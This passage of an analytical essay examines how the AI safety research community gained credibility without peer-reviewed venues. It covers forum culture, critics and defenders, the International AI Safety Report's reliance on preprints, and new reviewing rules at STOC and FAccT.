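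The 2016 reviews mostly support the rival account, because experts who read the papers closely were still unimpressed. Open Philanthropy also believed that the institute's "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic" communication had hurt the field's reputation. It thought this had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, and had made some reluctant to work on AI risk for fear of being associated with the institute. This supports the last part of the chain, that low standing kept people out, but Open Philanthropy attributed the low standing to how the institute communicated rather than to missing venues. It had no survey to back this up, although its staff and advisers knew many of the researchers concerned.

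### A research community with its own institutions

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and three colleagues later studied how the field had grown without relying on journals. In their qualitative study, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), they describe the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. They analysed its web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

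They argue that recruiting people and producing research reinforce each other. Their introduction imagines a computer science student who joins a reading group, discovers the forums, and decides to work on AI risk. The student takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. The forums therefore bring in new members and give them research to read. Philanthropic money helped the community spread these ideas. Some of it came from a fund that was backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried and closed after his exchange collapsed in 2022.

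Ahmed and colleagues studied how the community sustains itself. Their account explains how researchers could build a field without journals, since forums, prizes and donors provided readers, recognition and salaries. But the study did not compare reviewed with unreviewed work or measure academics' trust in either, so it cannot show that the lack of peer review caused academics to distrust the field.

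Someone posted the abstract and introduction on LessWrong. The few replies were mostly about long paragraphs and formatting, and one reader could not find the main point. That is a poor response to a serious outside description of the community, though a few comments on one post are weak evidence of what other members thought.

### Critics of missing review, and its defenders

An article in Transformer argues that by leaving academia, safety researchers gave up its guardrails and its "inherited legitimacy". It reports that researchers in natural language processing are frustrated with newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. They think the newcomers reinvent existing methods because they ignore mainstream venues. Reviewers who knew the older literature could prevent some of this duplication.

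The article also quotes researchers who compare studies of "scheming" AI with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They worry that a small, overlapping set of authors, many of whom expect superintelligence soon, may see rogue behaviour where there is none. Peer review would help only if some reviewers came from outside that set.

Defenders reply that experts do examine the work, but faster and outside peer-reviewed venues. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the quickest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years in other fields. The article also concedes that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum host detailed, good-faith discussions rarely seen in traditional venues. Ahmed is more critical of this haste. The description of a podcast episode, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/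 Shazeda Ahmed*, calls the community "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency".

Forum discussion can be as expert as peer review, but outsiders have much more trouble recognising that expertise. A law professor who finds two posts about AI deception cannot easily tell which one held up under hard questions from specialists and which one no specialist read. Academics could therefore reasonably discount good work even when experts had checked it carefully.

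The content of the forums also put academics off. Krueger has written that some of the more confident claims on LessWrong lead established researchers to conclude that its users don't know enough to realise how little they know. Publishing the same claims in a journal would not have made them more convincing.

### Standing gained by other routes

AI safety gained much of its present standing without new venues. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organised open letters on AI that many leading researchers signed. According to the institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017), the White House cited the letters in its reports on AI, and they helped make safety a much more mainstream research topic. The institute was praising its own campaign, but in this case endorsements and money came before reviewed papers and helped produce them. Its grants for safety research began in 2015,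 and within about eighteen months its grantees had published more than 40 academic papers.

Safety researchers could also work at AI companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI, which offered better resources than universities could and the prestige of working on leading systems. But a former OpenAI employee told Transformer that feedback from outside the research team was mostly about how a paper would look, and seldom about its rigour. Another former OpenAI researcher said claims about how good AI would be faced "a much, much lower bar" than claims about its dangers. Readers who distrust forum posts because friends review one another's work have similar reasons to distrust a company's account of its own product.

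Many people then joined the field. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Saphra calls safety a "super, super hot topic" and says academia has no shortage of students for it. This happened before the Alignment Journal had published any papers, so the lack of a dedicated journal cannot have been the main limit on the field's growth in those years.

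The lack of peer-reviewed venues may have discouraged people from working on governance, forecasting or agent theory, even though the field as a whole grew quickly. Nobody has shown how many people would otherwise have chosen those subjects.

### Preprints in the International AI Safety Report

Governments now rely on a survey that treats unreviewed research as evidence. They commissioned the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) drew on 96 experts, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had guidance from more than 100 experts.

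Specialists review early drafts of each chapter. The international panel, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups then review a combined draft. The advisers include Thomas Dietterich, the arXiv moderator, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is sceptical of many predictions about AI. Abigail Jacobs, a programme chair of FAccT 2027, informally reviewed the second edition. These reviewers come from a wider range of backgrounds than any journal's would, but they have less power, because the writers decide which comments to accept.

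The writers also cite sources that are not peer-reviewed. In the 2025 reference list, an asterisk marks anything an AI company published and any preprint with at least half its authors at such companies. The asterisk warns readers about conflicts of interest, and preprints by university researchers do not get one.

The International AI Safety Report also uses evidence that is newer than any preprint. Writing for the first edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before it was published in January, OpenAI released early test results for its o3 model, and Bengio added a note saying the results suggested that progress might remain fast or accelerate. He also warned that nothing was yet public about the model's real-world performance. The second edition cites AI companies' own security analyses as evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks.

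They have a good reason to accept such sources, because accepting only reviewed papers would lengthen the wait for conclusive data. They describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may adopt measures that do not work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm.

The share of preprints among the survey's references would show how much it depends on unreviewed work. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary by a British think tank, gives a total of 1,451 references for the second edition but does not separate preprints from reviewed papers. Anyone could sort the list by hand, though they would need to check which preprints a venue later accepted.

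The survey gives preprints a standing that their authors could not have given them. A minister can cite its conclusions because experts from many countries examined them, even if no journal reviewed the papers behind them. But those experts reviewed a summary of the evidence and did not check every proof or experiment it cites.

### What peer review certifies when papers are cheap

Peer review is also becoming a weaker guarantee. ICLR lists credibility with non-experts among the purposes of review in its explanation of the rules for its 2027 conference. A finished paper used to show at least that its authors understood the subject well enough to write it, but the conference's chairs warn that AI can now produce "paper-shaped objects" for users who cannot verify the main claims.

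STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, has responded with experiments. Its *Explaining the New Policies* gives the reasons for five rules.

| Rule for 2027 | Main reason |
|---|---|
| At most five submissions per author | Keeps the number of papers manageable |
| Authors are not anonymous | They should stand behind their work |
| Submissions are public | Discourages rushed drafts and lets reviewers use AI without breaching confidentiality |
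| Authors submit a video explaining the paper | Shows that they understand it |
| Everyone may use AI and must disclose it | AI helps both with research and with checking it |

STOC's organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, compared with about 800 in each of the two previous years, and the conference now lists 1,665. If every paper got three reviews, all written by the 99 committee members, each member would write about 50, compared with about 24 at the old volume. Outside reviewers share the work, but experts' time is clearly getting scarcer.

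The most original rule requires an author to appear in a video and talk for 20 to 30 minutes about the results, the ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties. The organisers say they are still mainly judging the paper, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, without considering its technical merits. That is defensible for a conference where people come to learn from one another, but it means that acceptance certifies the author's explanation as well as the result. Decisions are due on 1 February 2027, so it is too early to know whether the rules work.

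Other conferences are also adjusting. FAccT prohibited AI-generated text in 2026. According to *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026), it will allow such text for 2027 if authors disclose substantive uses and take full responsibility.

These changes affect AI risk papers differently depending on their subject. A computer can check the proofs in a paper on agent theory if they are written in a suitable formal language, which leaves reviewers to decide whether the assumptions and the result matter. No program can certify the liability paper's claims about negligence or fairness in that way, so it will still need human experts, just as more papers compete for their time.

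STOC's rules would also be awkward for the liability paper. STOC requires authors to submit their paper to arXiv before the conference deadline, but arXiv's computer science section now refuses position papers until a venue has accepted them. A conference for governance research that copied the rule would have to accept SSRN or another server instead. It should also ask more than one author to appear in the video. STOC requires only one, and the computer scientist could explain the 200 tasks but be unable to answer a question about causation.
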